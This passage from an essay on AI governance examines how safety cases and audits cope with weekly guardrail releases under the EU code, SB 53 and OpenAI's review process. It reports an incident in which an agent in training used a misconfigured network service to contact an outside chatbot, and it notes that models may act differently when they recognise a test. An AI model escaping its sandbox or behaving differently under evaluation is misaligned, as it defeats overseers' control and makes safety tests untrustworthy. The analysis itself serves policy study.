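The developer must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the justification. The code's examples include further training, new tools, a change in how people use the model, a serious incident, and evidence that the original tests were unreliable. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the developer must finish the new risk assessment and update the report before releasing the change. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says developers carry out the code's risk process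 before major decisions, such as releasing a new model or a significant update.

The code covers changes to the software around the model less clearly. Its examples don't include a new guardrail, though a developer would still have to update the report if a bad guardrail undermined the justification. The rule about finishing the update first refers to changes to the model, so a developer that did not count a router as part of the model could release a new router and update the report afterwards, within "a reasonable amount of time".

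The code also requires an update at least every six months for a developer's most capable models, unless a model's capabilities, tendencies, tools, and access are all unchanged. A developer that had replaced every guardrail around an unchanged model might therefore be excused from the regular update, even though the old safety tests would be out of date.

OpenAI's version of this commitment is looser. The company promises to "determine whether to update" its report every six months, and considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed. It doesn't mention the model's tendencies or tools in that exception. More usefully for frequent releases, OpenAI may run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or has reason to think a model's risks have changed. The results help it decide whether it needs stronger safeguards or a new report.

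After an update, the developer has five business days to give the EU's AI Office access to the new report, or up to 15 if it acts in good faith and supplies an interim version. With weekly releases, the office could receive the full report on release 41 when release 44 was already in use. The code requires each report to have a version number, a date and a list of changes, so the office could at least tell which release the report covered.

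### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to TensorFeed, an AI news site, the law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and review it at least once a year. If they make a material change to the framework, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The law leaves each developer to explain in its framework how it decides when a modification is substantial.

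A weekly change to a guardrail would rarely trigger any of this. The 30-day rule applies to the framework, which describes the developer's general approach and could stay the same through dozens of guardrail releases. The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but these are mainly severe events, such as deaths or large-scale damage. A fault like the one in release 41 would probably not qualify unless someone used a dangerous answer to cause a catastrophe.

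SB 53 doesn't require developers to hire an outside auditor. OpenAI has supported two other California bills, SB 813 on independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on standards for people who audit AI. In all these schemes, the company usually chooses and pays the auditor, and standards for auditors would help with that problem.

The EU code and SB 53 have the same gap because their duties apply to the model, while most of the weekly changes are in the software around it, which a different company may own. The proposal by Buhl and colleagues for frontier safety cases also leaves out downstream developers, who build products on other companies' models. If the example chat service rents its models, it is such a developer, and it could change its router every week without either law requiring it to tell anyone.

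### What developers do

The most detailed recent commitments come from OpenAI and concern model training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documents before a company continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Ideally these documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

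卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, describes how the review works:

1. The training team writes the case, which covers the model's training, the sealed-off environment it runs in, and the monitoring of its behaviour.
2. Another member of staff writes a dissenting report, which looks for holes in the case and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
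3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.
4. Auditors get enough access to check whether the case is valid.
5. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, the company activates a plan to pause all the affected runs.

The individual veto makes it considerably more likely that a fatal flaw will stop the run. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 30% chance of recognising the flaw. If any one of them can stop the run, the chance that they stop it is 66%. If two had to agree, the chance would be only 22%. These figures assume that the reviewers judge independently, which is less true if they all read the same document and hear the same presentation. The dissenting report helps by giving them a second account of the risk.

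The fifth step matters most for a system that changes, because it ties the case to a decision, so that a false premise stops the work and doesn't just leave the document out of date. OpenAI had recently had to do something similar. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, describes how an agent in training used a badly configured network service on 20 September to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors noticed within 15 minutes, a person began to investigate three minutes later, and staff stopped the job after two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers.

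The chat company could borrow parts of this procedure, but it couldn't hold a full review every week. If a dissenting report took one day, writing one every week would take about a fifth of one person's working year, which is manageable. But three executives who had to approve a safety case every Thursday would soon sign without reading it. The dissenting report and the veto would be more useful for changes the company's change plan doesn't cover, such as a new underlying model or a looser filter.

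OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes a broader system in which a model passes through three stages. Researchers first train and test it in a sealed environment, staff then use it for real work, and finally the public gets access. Before each move, a safety review assesses both the model and its safeguards. When staff start using the model, OpenAI sets up its classifiers against cyberattacks and biological weapons as it would for the public, so it can see them working before release.

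These reviews happen when a model moves to the next stage. When OpenAI retrains a classifier after public release, no model changes stage, so the retraining would not by itself trigger a review. The company does investigate any safeguard that fails after release, even if the failure did no harm, according to 日本時事新聞. That is a sensible rule for faults like the one in release 41, but it only works if somebody notices them.

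Anthropic's bug bounties before significant changes to its classifiers check changed safeguards more directly. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's safety framework provides for revising a safety case after deployment in response to new red-team results and new thinking about threats. This helps when attackers improve, but it does not necessarily make the company recheck a case when its own engineers change a filter.

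*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published in October 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, also finds that rapid progress has outpaced several of the methods developers use to manage risk, and that some risks now arise during development, before release. The institute wants to work with developers on good practice, which could later become formal technical standards, and isn't seeking to impose requirements. Given how late the European standards are, a company that needs a rule for weekly guardrail releases in 2027 will probably have to write its own.

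David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches and left the company in 2026, doubts that more rules would be enough. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he blames the company's culture and thinks it moves from launch to launch too fast to take proper care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. This is one person's account, but few people have been better placed to see how safety documents and launch dates affect each other.

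### Do AI safety cases mislead?

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, makes a more basic objection. Westover objects to a proposal under which a company could deploy a model only after arguing convincingly that it would not cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors found the argument unconvincing, the company would have to halt development until it had dealt with their concerns.

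Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model is safe once it is capable enough to be dangerous. Reviewers will therefore have to rely on judgement without agreed principles, and their decisions will be confusing and open to dispute. They will also be under great pressure to let development continue, and assessments are unlikely to produce strong evidence of danger even when the danger is high. Westover expects reviewers in that position to approve dangerous models, and companies to carry on as before with "a stamp of approval".

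The history of safety cases gives this argument some support. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but the official review by Charles Haddon-Cave (2009) found that the people who prepared it had missed the dangers that led to the fire. Many of those involved had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the case as paperwork. The Nimrod was a well-understood machine in an industry that had long experience with safety cases, and reviewers of a new kind of AI model have less knowledge and experience to draw on.

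Westover has other objections to the proposal. A company can create danger without deploying anything, for example if spies steal its methods. No one can write down what a good case looks like, so regulators may favor some companies for reasons unrelated to safety. The process could also delay useful models for too long. Westover isn't against assessing risk, but wants limits that don't depend on anyone's assessment of a particular model, such as a ban on using models less than six months old for AI research.

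The main argument for a written case is that it exposes its assumptions to people who can challenge them. Buhl and colleagues start from the principle that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough. Without a case, a company still makes the same judgement, but outsiders can't see what it is based on. Feakins and colleagues likewise describe a safety case as an argument that its authors must be able to defend.

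The misuse case by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues contains a misprinted risk formula. Any reader can find and correct the mistake because the formula is in print. If the developer had only announced that experts considered the risk acceptable, nobody outside could have found it. Similarly, Haddon-Cave could show where the reasoning about the Nimrod went wrong because it had been written down. His review recommended making cases shorter and clearer rather than giving them up.

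This reply works only if critics can read the case, and they often can't. Companies usually share SOC 2 reports only with customers who agree to keep them confidential. Under the EU code, the AI Office gets the full Model Report, but companies don't have to give it to the public. OpenAI's guidelines let internal oversight bodies and auditors see its training cases. A certificate without the case gives readers a conclusion but no argument or evidence to challenge, which is close to what Westover fears.

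The objection also applies more to some claims than to others. It is hard to test whether a very capable model would deceive its developers, because the model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Westover's argument is strong here, and an auditor's approval could easily create more confidence than the evidence justifies. But two test requests can show whether a router sends requests about chemical weapons to the stricter model. Most claims about guardrails fall between these two. The company can measure how often a filter catches known attacks, but has to use judgement about attacks nobody has invented yet.

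Westover's objections apply to AI safety cases in general, because all of them would remain if companies released new software only once a year. Robinson's criticism is partly about frequent change, since a slower schedule would give staff more time for each launch. Audits lag behind the version in use almost entirely because of frequent change.

The two kinds of problem can make each other worse. Someone has to judge whether the existing assurance case still applies to each weekly release, and each time there is pressure to say yes. After a year, the company may have made 52 such judgements, while an outside auditor has examined one or two versions. If the certificate gave the version tested, the test date and the number of safeguard changes since, customers could at least see how much they are relying on the company's own word.
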